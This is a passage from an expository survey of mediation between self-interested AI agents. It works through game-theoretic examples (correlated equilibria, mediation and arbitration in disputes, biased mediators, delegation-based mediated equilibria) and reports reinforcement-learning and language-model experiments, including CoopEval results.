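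A mediator can also measure the distance between agents' positions and propose a compromise that lies between them. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulate groups of agents trying to agree on a sentence. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. The mediator picks two groups and has GPT-3.5 write a sentence that lies between their positions, but closer to the larger group's. Agents vote on whether to move to the new sentence, and the process ends when a majority supports the same one.

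This assumes that the mediator already knows every agent's ideal sentence. It also assumes that agents value a sentence by how close its meaning is to their ideal, which can be badly wrong. "The backend will be in Rust" and "The backend will be in Go" are very similar in meaning, but for two of the migration agents, one means success and the other failure. Majority support also doesn't help when only two agents are in dispute.

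Even a text that everyone approves may not settle anything. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that high ratings for the Habermas Machine's statements can't show whether people found common ground or the machine found wording that all of them could tolerate. The difference would soon become clear once agents had to act on the text. All three migration agents might approve "The backend will use the most suitable language", and each would then keep using its own preferred language. A mediator could guard against this by asking each agent, before the vote, which files it would change if the draft were adopted.

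## Mediators that advise: shared signals and confidential information

Once a mediator has found an outcome that suits both agents, it still has to get them to carry it out. A mediator that can only advise cannot reward or punish the agents, so its advice works only if each agent does better by following it.

### A coin that both agents can see

In the format game, a match gives one agent 5 and the other 3, and both lose 2 on a mismatch. With three rounds of announcements, each agent averaged 2.99. Suppose a mediator instead tosses a coin in view of both agents, and recommends ordinary language on heads and the structured format on tails. If both agents follow the advice, their formats always match and each averages 4.

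Madmon and Tennenholtz check that neither agent gains by disobeying. On heads, agent 1 gets 5 by using language and would get −2 by switching, because agent 2 will use language too. Agent 2 prefers tails, but it gets 3 by obeying and would get −2 by disobeying. On tails, the roles are reversed.

The agent that loses the toss has to be fairly confident that the winner will obey. Suppose the coin lands heads, and agent 2 thinks agent 1 will use language with probability *p*. Agent 2 expects 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from language and −2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from the structured format, so language is better for it only if *p* is above 7/12, or about 58%. Agent 1, which won the toss, needs to be only about 42% confident that agent 2 will use language.

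Two agents can toss such a coin without a mediator. They each announce 0 or 1 at the same time, and they treat matching numbers as heads. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't influence the result. A mediator is harder to replace when the agents need to receive different information.

### Telling each agent only its own part

Suppose agents A and B share a test server, and each can run a short set of tests or a full one. This is a game of Chicken, because each agent wants to run the full set only if the other doesn't.

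| | B runs short tests | B runs full tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs short tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A runs full tests** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two Nash equilibria, one agent runs the full set and the other runs the short set. In a third, each agent runs the short set two-thirds of the time. Short tests earn an average of 6 × ⅔ + 2 × ⅓ = 4.67, and full tests earn an average of 7 × ⅔ = 4.67. The server crashes one time in nine.

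A public coin flip that decides who runs the full tests would prevent crashes, but each agent would average only 4.5. Both agents would do better if they ran short tests. But if the mediator announced that plan, each would know the other was about to run short tests and would switch to full tests to get 7.

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that private recommendations can get around this. The mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both agents run short tests, only A runs full tests, or only B does. It then tells each agent only its own part.

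If A hears "full", it knows B heard "short", so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If A hears "short", B is equally likely to have heard either. A then expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying, so it obeys. The same holds for B, and each agent averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. Privacy makes this possible, because an agent told to run short tests can't rule out that the other will run full ones.

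A rule like this is a correlated equilibrium, meaning a rule for drawing recommendations such that each agent does best to follow its own if the others follow theirs. Formally, for every agent *i*, every recommendation *r* it might receive and every alternative *d*,

Σ P(*r*, *s*) × [*u*(*r*, *s*) − *u*(*d*, *s*)] ≥ 0.

Here *s* is what the other agents are told, P is the probability of that combination, *u* is agent *i*'s payoff, and the sum runs over every possible *s*. Obeying must be at least as good as disobeying, on average over what the others may have been told.

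In the test-server game, let *x* be the probability that both agents hear "short", *y* that only A hears "full", *z* that only B does, and *w* that both do. When A hears "short", obeying is worth 6*x* + 2*z* and disobeying 7*x*, so the rule needs 2*z* ≥ *x*. The other three constraints follow in the same way:

- B hears "short": 2*y* ≥ *x*
- A hears "full": *y* ≥ 2*w*
- B hears "full": *z* ≥ 2*w*

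To get the highest total payoff, the mediator should set *w* to 0 and make *x* as large as the constraints allow. Adding the two "short" constraints gives *x* ≤ *y* + *z*, so *x* can be at most one half. The best rule that treats the agents alike therefore recommends short tests to both agents half the time and a full test to each agent alone a quarter of the time.

| How the agents choose | Average payoff for each | Chance of a crash |
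|---|---|---|
| Public coin | 4.50 | 0% |
| Each at random | 4.67 | 11% |
| Aumann's one-third rule | 5.00 | 0% |
| Best symmetric rule | 5.25 | 0% |

Finding the best rule is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but the number of joint plans doubles with each extra agent that has two choices, and passes a million with twenty such agents.

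### When agents ignore the advice

The weights in those constraints come from the agents' payoffs, so a mediator that has the payoffs wrong may give advice that an agent does better to ignore. Suppose A actually gets 7.5 from running full tests alone, but the mediator thinks it gets 7. Under the best symmetric rule, when A is told "short", there is a two-thirds chance that B has been told the same. A would then expect 4.67 from obeying and 5 from disobeying. It would therefore run full tests every time, and the server would crash whenever B had been told to run full tests, which is a quarter of the time.

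Aumann's rule would still work despite this mistake, because A would expect 4 from obeying and 3.75 from disobeying. The rule works as long as the payoff from running full tests alone is no more than 8. A mediator that is unsure of its model may therefore do better to give up the extra 0.25 per agent in exchange for this margin for error.

A mediator could also learn from how agents respond. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) studies a mediator that knows its own goal but not the players' payoffs, in games that may have several moves. The mediator estimates how much each player would gain by departing from its recommendations, and uses the estimates to choose better ones. The paper bounds how far the resulting advice can fall short of the best, and the bound depends partly on the errors in those estimates. To keep agents obedient, the mediator needs to know only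 how much each would gain or lose by disobeying, not their full objectives. It would need to know more if its goal were to make the agents as well off as possible.

The agents also have to trust that the mediator draws its recommendations with the stated probabilities. Suppose A suspects that the mediator tells both agents to run short tests 60% of the time, only A to run full tests 20% of the time, and only B to run full tests the other 20%. On hearing "short", A would put the chance that B had also heard "short" at 75%. A would then expect a payoff of 5.25 from running full tests and 5 from obeying, so it would disobey. This suspicion is reasonable because the total payoff is highest when both run short tests, and a mediator that cares about the total will be tempted to recommend that too often. The mediator has to follow its rule even when breaking it would help both agents that day.

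No rule for drawing recommendations helps in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the contract example, company 1 does better with the cheap model whatever company 2 does, so it gains by ignoring any advice to use the expensive one. The only correlated equilibrium is the outcome the companies would have reached without a mediator, where each gets 3.90.

### Hiding weakness from a strong opponent

So far, the agents have known everything about the game except what the other agent would do. Often each agent also has private information, such as how well it would do in a fight.

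Suppose two agents dispute 100 hours of computing time. If they fight by stopping each other's jobs, they waste 30 hours. Each agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. In a fight, a strong agent gets all 70 remaining hours against a weak one, while evenly matched agents get 35 each. A strong agent that doesn't know its opponent's strength can expect (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 hours from fighting, so it will refuse an even split of 50.

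Hörner, Morelli and Squintani analysed this problem in *Mediation and Peace* (2015), with disputes between states in mind. They compared a mediator with an arbitrator that can enforce its rulings. In both cases, each side privately reports whether it is strong or weak. The table shows the plans that make peace most likely in the example.

| Reports | Arbitrator's ruling | Mediator's proposal |
|---|---|---|
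| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 62.5–37.5 | 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 half the time, otherwise a fight | 50–50 half the time, otherwise no proposal |

The mediator can't use the arbitrator's plan, because a strong agent offered 62.5 hours would realise that its opponent was weak and would fight for 70. So the mediator sometimes offers it 70, which it has no reason to refuse, and sometimes 50, keeping the average at 62.5.

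The strong agent accepts 50 because it can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Two strong agents receive that offer half the time, and mixed pairs three-eighths of the time, so the chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7. Fighting would yield an average of 70 × 3/7 + 35 × 4/7 = 50, the same as the offer. Peace holds in 87.5% of disputes, the same share as under the arbitrator. Hörner and colleagues prove that mediation and arbitration are equally effective throughout their model.

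A weak agent also has to be willing to admit that it is weak. If it does, it gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. If it claims to be strong, it averages 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and otherwise ends up in a fight and gets nothing. Its overall average is the same 43.75, so it gains nothing by lying.

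If the mediator always proposed an even split when both agents claimed to be strong, lying would be worth 56.25 to a weak agent, and every weak agent would lie. The mediator must therefore be able to commit to walking away from some disputes that it could settle. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that without this commitment, mediation may work no better than direct talks.

Direct talks do worse in this example because an agent that admits weakness reveals it to its opponent. A strong opponent then insists on 70 every time, which leaves an honest weak agent with 40 on average. Weak agents stay honest only if two agents that claim to be strong fight 80% of the time instead of 50%, so peace holds in only 80% of disputes. Even this result assumes that the agents share a random signal that decides when their talks fail.

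The result depends on which information is private. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, found that mediation could achieve nothing in their model that direct talks couldn't. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference to the private information in that model, which is how much a fight would harm each side rather than how likely each is to win. If the harm to my opponent doesn't affect what I would get from a fight, hiding it won't make me more willing to settle. For AI agents, hiding an opponent's tight deadline may therefore matter less than hiding that the opponent could easily be locked out. Fey and Ramsay's model also assumes an unbiased mediator with no information of its own and no money to offer.

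Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested mediation on 144 volunteers, mostly students. A computer acted as the mediator, and its plan stayed on a screen that everyone could see. Among the half who played with the numbers in this example, weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57% of the time, compared with 31% when they wrote directly to their opponents. But peace was no more common with the mediator, and fell well short of the predicted 87.5%.

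One reason is that the best plan leaves strong agents indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting. If a tenth of weak agents claim to be strong, a strong agent offered 50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak one. Fighting is then worth 50.3, so every strong agent does better to refuse the even split. Casella and colleagues found that players refused less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit of more honest reports. This fragility isn't the whole explanation, because peace also fell short among the other half of the volunteers, who played a version with fewer strong players and a plan that hid nothing.

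A mediator could leave a margin here too by offering mixed pairs the even split only a quarter of the time and making proposals to strong pairs three-eighths of the time. Weak agents would then do strictly better by being honest, and strong agents offered 50 could expect only 49 from fighting. If everyone followed the plan, peace would hold in 84% of disputes, still more than direct talks can achieve. The plan would also still work if a tenth of weak agents lied. It is an open question whether people or AI agents would follow it more closely than the fragile one.

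### Bargainers that look obstinate

Confidentiality might also help agents bargaining in a war of attrition. In Abreu and Gul's model, an agent that offers a compromise reveals that it isn't obstinate, and its opponent then holds out for its own full demand. A mediator that passed on each concession immediately would expose the agent in the same way.

John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, described a more discreet method. The mediator asks each side privately whether it would accept a particular package, and announces a deal only if both say yes. An agent seems to risk nothing by saying yes, because its opponent finds out only if the opponent said yes too.

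*Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning, 2021) shows that this method can help, but only if the mediator sometimes fails to suggest a deal that both sides have accepted. In an example from an earlier draft (Fanning, 2019), two agents divide a surplus of 1. Each demands 0.75 and has a 25% chance of being obstinate. Without a mediator, a flexible agent can expect 0.25, the same as if it had given in at the start.

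Suppose the mediator suggests an even split and always announces a deal that both agents accept. If every flexible agent said yes, an agent that said yes and heard nothing would know that its opponent was obstinate, and would give in at once. But then a flexible agent would do better to say no, because its opponent would mistake it for an obstinate one and give it 0.75 instead of the 0.5 from the deal. Fanning proves that the agents end up with exactly the same outcomes as they would without a mediator. The online appendix to the published paper extends this result to mediation that continues during the talks.

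Now suppose the mediator announces only 79% of the deals that both agents accept. An agent that says yes and hears nothing can't tell whether its opponent said no or the mediator withheld the deal. Its estimate that the opponent is obstinate rises from 25% to about 62%, instead of to 100%, so it may hold out for some time. A flexible agent that said no, hoping to get 0.75, would have to wait for it, and the delay would cancel out the benefit of the larger share. Flexible agents are therefore willing to say yes, and each can expect 0.40. If the mediator announced more than 79% of accepted deals, silence would be a stronger sign of obstinacy, opponents would give in sooner, and flexible agents would again do better by saying no.

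If each agent's message had an 11% chance of getting lost, the mediator wouldn't have to withhold deals on purpose. Lost messages prevented coordination in Rubinstein's email game, but here they give an agent an innocent explanation for silence.

The method helps less when more agents are obstinate. If the chance that an agent is obstinate were 50%, the mediator could announce only 38% of accepted deals, and a flexible agent could expect 0.30. Above 62%, the method would fail in this example. A flexible agent gives in quickly when its opponent is probably obstinate, so an agent that pretends to be obstinate doesn't have to wait long. This kind of mediation may therefore help little where most users set hard limits for their agents.

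Better timing helps somewhat. *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023) finds that the best mediator collects private information immediately but waits before suggesting agreements. It settles disputes between flexible agents early, and at first delays any agreement involving an obstinate one. The delay discourages flexible agents from posing as obstinate, since they would have to wait longer for their opponents to give in. In the example with a 50% chance of obstinacy, the 2019 draft puts the payoff at 0.32. The draft also finds that the best method always helps agents that dislike risk, because a compromise replaces a gamble on who will give in first. Similar reasoning applies to disputes over several issues, such as the one over the cluster's processors and storage, where each agent can get what it values most.

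The evidence for mediation among people is stronger than the theory alone would suggest. Fanning cites a trial by Emery and colleagues (1991), who randomly assigned mediation in contested custody cases. Parents settled 89% of the mediated cases out of court, compared with 28% of the others. But human mediators also acknowledge grievances and establish facts that both sides accept, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference came from keeping concessions confidential.

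### Mediators that want a deal too much

When a mediator has information of its own, the agents may not believe what it tells them. In the dispute over deliveries, a higher price would cost the buyer's agent 3 and a stoppage would cost it 10, so it should pay the higher price if the supplier's threat is more than 30% likely to be real. Suppose a mediator privately thinks the threat is 20% likely to be real.

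If the mediator only wants to prevent a stoppage, it will say the threat is serious, because the buyer will pay if it believes the warning. It would say the same if it thought the chance was 80%. The buyer therefore learns nothing from the warning, even when it is true.

In Kydd's (2003) model of international mediation, *Which Side Are You On?*, a mediator that tells one side its opponent is weak encourages that side to offer less, which makes conflict more likely. A mediator that only wants peace will therefore always describe the opponent as strong. Kydd concludes that a warning about the opponent's strength is credible only if the mediator is somewhat biased towards the side it is warning.

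In the supplier example, suppose a stoppage would also cost the mediator 10, and it minds the higher price *β* times as much as the buyer does. When it thinks the threat is 20% likely to be real, it expects to lose 3*β* if the buyer pays and 2 if the buyer refuses. It will report the weak threat honestly only if *β* is above two-thirds. But if the mediator were too biased, with *β* above 2.7, it would tell the buyer to refuse even when the threat was 80% likely to be real.

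Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982, the American mediator Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, warned Argentina that Britain would fight over the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Argentina's leader didn't believe it. In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Serbia to accept NATO's terms, and Kydd attributes this to Russia's sympathy for Serbia. Both cases fit the theory, but neither mediator was neutral, so they don't directly test whether neutral mediators fail.

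Hörner and colleagues' mediator avoids Kydd's problem because it has no information of its own to misreport and follows a plan that both sides know. Kydd objects that such a mediator is an automaton, since one that wanted peace would not walk away from a dispute it could settle. Casella and colleagues answer that professional mediators have long-term reputations to protect. For software, being an automaton is an advantage, because agents can check afterwards whether a simple program followed its rule if the rule is published and the program's random draws are recorded. A language model told to get two agents to agree is closer to the mediator Kydd describes, which wants peace and would not walk away.

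Others question whether bias matters as much as Kydd suggests. *Biased Mediation* finds that when private information matters a lot, disputants will accept a mediator that isn't too biased, and that such a mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, accept that bias can make a mediator credible but argue that other things can too. Democratic governments, for example, face worse political consequences for deceiving the parties, because their media are more likely to find out. A mediator among AI agents would face a similar deterrent if the agents' users could read its messages to both sides after the dispute and replace it if it had lied.

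## Mediators that act for the agents

Advice can't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains by defecting even if it trusts the adviser. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a stronger mediator, which moves for the agents that delegate to it. The moves it chooses can depend on which agents have delegated, and the agents know its whole plan before they decide whether to delegate. If each agent does best by delegating when all the others do, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

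### Delegating in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies' agents each hold data the other needs, and each can share or withhold it. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) use payoffs that fit this example. Both agents get 2 if both share and 0 if both withhold. If only one shares, it loses 5 and the other gets 7. Each agent does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.

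The agents can now delegate their choice to a mediator. If both delegate, it shares for both. If only one delegates, it withholds for that agent.

| | B withholds | B shares | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **A shares** | −5, 7 | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| **A delegates** | 0, 0 | 7, −5 | 2, 2 |

A can compare its options in each column:

- If B withholds, the mediator withholds for A, so A gets 0. It would also get 0 by withholding on its own, and −5 by sharing.
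- If B shares without delegating, the mediator still withholds for A, so A gets 7. It would also get 7 by withholding on its own, and 2 by sharing.
- If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 0 by withholding and −5 by sharing.

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives and is better than each of them in at least one column, which makes it weakly dominant. The same holds for B, so both can safely delegate, and each gets 2.

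This works where a promise would fail because A doesn't have to rely on B. If B doesn't delegate to the mediator, the mediator withholds A's data, just as A would have done. But this works only if neither agent can delegate and then secretly withhold its data.

Both agents withholding is still an equilibrium, because A gains nothing by delegating if B is certain to withhold. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if B will delegate with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 2*p* higher from delegating than from withholding. Even if using the mediator reduced A's payoff by 0.1, A would do better to delegate whenever it thought B was more than 5% likely to delegate.

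*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a variant in which each agent submits a move and also says whether it delegates. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, the mediator has both agents cooperate if both delegate and both submit "defect". Otherwise, the submitted moves stand. Each agent can therefore delegate and submit "defect" as its fallback, so nobody has to write a separate plan for when only one agent delegates.

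### When delegation can reach the best total

In a symmetric game, all the agents have the same options, and swapping any two agents swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else. Ivanov and colleagues report Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. The agents only have to tell the mediator whether they are delegating.

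To see why, suppose the mediator finds the joint plan with the highest total payoff and draws lots for who plays which part, so each agent can expect an equal share of that total. Every symmetric game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike. If one agent refuses, the mediator has the others play such an equilibrium of the original game, and the agent that refused can't get more than its payoff in that equilibrium. That payoff is the same for everyone, so it can't exceed an equal share of the highest total, and no agent gains by refusing.

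In the test-server game, the best private recommendations gave each agent 5.25 on average, but a mediator that acts for the agents can get each of them 6, the payoff when both run short tests. If both agents delegate, the mediator runs short tests for both. If only one delegates, it runs full tests for that agent, and the other can then get at most 2, by running short tests.

But delegating is no longer weakly dominant. If B runs full tests on its own and A delegates, the mediator also runs full tests for A, the server crashes, and A gets 0. A would have got 2 by running short tests. So A should delegate only if it is fairly confident that B will either delegate too or run short tests.

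This guarantee does not hold in asymmetric games. The plan with the highest total payoff may leave one agent worse off than if it had refused, and assigning roles by lot can't fix this if only that agent can play the losing role.

### Threats fixed in advance

The mediator's plan for agents that stay out acts as a threat. In *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, Peleg and Procaccia show how such a threat could keep voters honest. Three agents rank five options, *a* to *e*, and each ballot gives 4 points to its first choice, 3 to its second and so on down to 0. If all three vote honestly, *b* wins with 9 points and *a* comes second with 8. Agent 1 prefers *a* to *b*, so it swaps *b* with its last choice, *e*, on its ballot. This cuts *b* to 6 points, so *a* wins.

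Suppose agents 2 and 3 have delegated their votes to a mediator. If agent 1 refuses to delegate, the mediator can put *e* at the top of both delegated ballots. Then *e* wins, and agent 1 would have done better to delegate and let the mediator cast an honest ballot on its behalf.

The punishment would also hurt agents 2 and 3, because all three agents rank *e* last. If they could call it off after agent 1 deviated, they would, and agent 1 would have no reason to fear it. The threat therefore works only if the mediator commits in advance to a response it can't change. Hörner and colleagues' mediator similarly had to commit to walking away from some disputes that it could settle. The threat can deter a lie, but the example doesn't show how anyone would detect one, because it assumes that everyone's preferences are already known.

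Peleg and Procaccia distinguish between simple mediators, which see only which agents have declined to delegate, and informed mediators, which also see what those agents are doing. The extra information can help a mediator choose a punishment, but it can also lead the mediator to give in to an agent that refuses to delegate. In the game between Rust and Go, a working backend is worth 3 to the agent whose language it uses and 1 to the other. If both agents delegate, the mediator tosses a coin for the language, and each averages 2. If B refuses, the mediator builds in Rust on A's behalf, whatever B does. B can then get at most 1, so it does better to delegate.

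But suppose the mediator sees that B has started building in Go and switches A to Go to avoid a clash. B then gets 3 by refusing, so it will refuse. To be useful here, an informed mediator must be able to ignore what it sees, even if that causes a clash in this case.

### Groups that refuse together

A plan that deters each agent from refusing on its own may still fail if several refuse together. In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group of agents can make all its members better off by refusing together. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that mediators can achieve this stability in many games where the agents could not achieve it without one.

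Suppose three agents can each put an hour of work into a shared tool. Each hour of work produces benefits worth two hours, split equally among them. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 2 − 1 = 1 hour. But an agent gets back only two-thirds of an hour for each hour it puts in, so each does better by contributing nothing.

A mediator could contribute for all three agents if all delegate, and contribute nothing if any agent refuses. A single agent that refuses can then get no more than 0. If two refuse together, they can get at most 2 × ⅔ − 1 = ⅓ each, by contributing without the third. Both payoffs are less than the 1 each agent gets when all three delegate, so this is a strong mediated equilibrium.

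Suppose three agents share nine hours on a machine, and any two of them can lock out the third and split the time. If all three delegate, the mediator gives them three hours each. No agent gains by refusing to delegate alone, but two that refuse together can lock out the third and get 4.5 hours each. The mediator can't stop them, because it controls only the agent they have locked out. An equal split is therefore not stable against groups.

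The same problem affects majority decisions. In an example from Peleg and Procaccia, five agents vote for one of four options, and *a* wins with two votes. The other three split their votes, although they all rank *a* last. They can all do better by electing *b*, and a mediator with only two votes can't punish them for it. As far as Peleg and Procaccia know, every common voting rule has this weakness, so they design other rules under which no group can gain this way.

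What a mediator knows also affects which groups it can keep cooperating. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators with different information and describes a natural type that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups in a very wide class of games. Navigation software is similar, since drivers can let it choose their routes or ignore it.

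### Training a mediator alongside the agents

In longer games, nobody may know the best plan in advance, so Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by reinforcement learning while the agents were also learning. Each agent learned only from its own payoff and could delegate to the mediator as one of its moves. The mediator's reward was the total payoff of the agents that had delegated. The mediator used a single neural network that took the current group of delegators as an input, so it could learn a different policy for every possible group.

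In the data-sharing game, the agents learned to share less than 1% of the time without a mediator. When they had one, they delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to share 98% of the time when both agents delegated and about 1% of the time when only one did. Nobody had told it to protect an agent that delegated alone, but it learned to because it was then maximising only that agent's payoff.

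This simple goal failed with three agents. In a game with the same payoffs as the shared tool, a mediator that maximises its group's total payoff will contribute whenever at least two agents delegate. The third agent then does better by staying out, because it gets 4/3 without contributing and would get only 1 by joining. The two that delegated get ⅓ each.

To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints:

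- An agent that delegates must get at least as much, on average, as it would have got by staying out.
- An agent that stays out must get no more, on average, than it would have got by delegating.

The mediator had to learn how to meet these constraints. During training, it estimated what every agent would get both inside and outside the group. When it chose a move for agent *i*, it tried to maximise

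(total payoff of the group) + λ × (payoff of *i*) − (weighted payoffs of the agents outside).

If agent *i* would have done better outside the group, the weight λ rose and the mediator acted more in that agent's interest. The weight penalizing an outsider's payoff rose when the outsider did better than it would have inside, and the mediator learned to benefit it less.

With three agents, the mediator's best plan that meets both constraints is to contribute for everyone if all three delegate, and to contribute 75% of the time if only two do. An agent that doesn't delegate then expects a payoff of 4/3 × ¾ = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator came close to this plan, contributing 77% of the time when two agents delegated.

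The table shows the average payoff in games of this kind, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The benefit of each contribution also varied with the number of agents.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises only the total | Mediator with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With ten agents, a group benefited from contributing only if it had at least six members. The agents delegated to the constrained mediator 96% of the time, but to the unconstrained one only 16% of the time.

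The 75% plan leaves an agent indifferent between joining and staying out, so a small error can make staying out the better choice. At 77%, an outsider can expect 1.03, slightly more than it would get by joining. A mediator that contributed nothing unless everyone delegated would discourage staying out more strongly, but then a single outsider would leave the others with no benefit from delegating. Ivanov and colleagues wanted a mediator that could tolerate occasional defectors. They also argue that agents discover the benefits of delegating more easily if smaller groups benefit too.

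The mediator guards against a single agent refusing, but not against several refusing together. The number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent, and 25 agents can form more than 33 million. For this reason, the paper leaves strong mediated equilibria, which would also guard against groups, to future work.

### When the highest total is unfair

Maximising the total can also fail with two agents if their positions differ. In another game from Ivanov and colleagues, both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. The second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and itself 0. Sacrifice gives the highest total, 5 instead of 4, so the mediator without constraints learned to choose it. The second agent could get 1 by defecting, so it almost never delegated to the mediator, and the benefits of mediation disappeared.

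Under the constraints, the mediator's best plan is to choose between cooperation and the sacrifice with equal probability. The second agent then averages 1, the same as if it had refused to delegate, and the total averages 4.5. The trained mediator chose cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. Both agents delegated at least 98% of the time, and the total averaged about 4.35.

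This is an equilibrium, but it is arguably unfair to the second agent. When both delegated, the first agent averaged about 3.2 and the second about 1.2, barely more than it would have got without a mediator. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the mediator would choose the sacrifice only one time in twelve, giving the first agent 2.25 and the second 1.83. The constraints ensure that no agent loses by delegating, but they don't determine how the gains are divided.

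### How long an agent commits

Ivanov and colleagues also varied the commitment window, the number of steps the mediator controls each time an agent delegates to it. A longer window lets the mediator choose actions that bring the agent a loss now but a larger gain later.

The clearest example has two steps. If both agents cooperate in the first step, agent 1 loses 1 and agent 2 gains 4. If both cooperate in the second, each gains 2. Both get 0 in any step where both defect. When the agents could decide separately at each step whether to delegate to the mediator, agent 1 delegated about 1% of the time in the first step, because it would have lost 1. When they had to decide once for both steps, agent 1 delegated 99% of the time, because it would gain 1 overall.

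The window also made a large difference in a ten-turn, three-agent version of the contribution game, in which early contributions build up over time. The figures are average payoffs on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| | Decide every turn | Decide once for all ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that maximises only the total | 0.145 | 0.963 |
| Mediator with both constraints | 0.478 | 0.986 |

With the long window, even the mediator without constraints did well, because no agent could stay in while the payoffs were good and leave when it was time to contribute. But an agent that hands over control for ten turns also can't leave if the mediator performs badly, so a long window requires more trust.

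These were small games in which the researchers knew the best outcome. During training, the mediator could see every agent's payoffs, including those of agents that had not delegated. A mediator between two companies' agents would usually have to estimate those payoffs.

### A mediator that only picks who goes first

Agents may be reluctant to hand over their moves completely. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a mediator that only chooses which agent moves first in each round. That can be enough to prevent a clash. If A moves first in the game of choosing between Rust and Go, it builds in Rust, and B's best move is to do the same. If they take turns going first, each gets its favourite half the time.

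Taking turns isn't always the best rule. In the researchers' version of Chicken, a leader that drives straight gets 7 and its follower gets 2, but if the leader brakes, both get 6. Two agents that alternate as leader for four rounds get 18 each if the leader always drives straight, compared with 24 each if the leader always brakes.

The mediator tries to maximize the total payoff of the worst-off agent. It records what each agent has received so far and can reward a fair leader by letting it lead again. This incentive disappears in the last round because there is no future turn to lose. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to move some of one agent's payoff to another at the end of the game. This power makes the mediator more like an arbitrator, because the agents can't refuse the transfer.

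The full system reached the fairest possible outcome in Chicken with both two and four agents, and came close in a prisoner's dilemma. It did better than using a fixed leader, taking turns, or letting the agents vote for a leader. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often couldn't agree. Without the threat at the end, leaders learned to act fairly in every round except the last.

In a more complex task, agents moved around a grid and collected resources together. A leader could choose an item worth 5 to itself and 1 to its follower, or one worth 4 to each. When both agents had a selfish option, only the full system consistently led them to choose the fair option.

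Followers in these games always made the best immediate response to the leader's move. In a real dispute over a backend, B might refuse to follow, and then choosing A as leader would not resolve the dispute.

### Language models that design their own mediator

The agents in these experiments learned over many thousands of games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, instead gave a mediator to language models, which had to understand it from a written description. They believe theirs is the first such test. They told each model to maximise its own points and used four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

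- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
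- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The researchers tested every possible match-up three times.

Before each game with a mediator, every player proposed a plan. A plan listed what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegators, and the mediator had to make the same move for every delegator. The players then voted for every plan they approved of. The plan with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or move for itself.

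Tewolde and colleagues compared this kind of mediation with other arrangements. Under repetition, the same players met again and could see recent moves. Under contracts, the players proposed payments that rewarded or penalised particular moves, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed. The figures below are the reported average payoffs for each game, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

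| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
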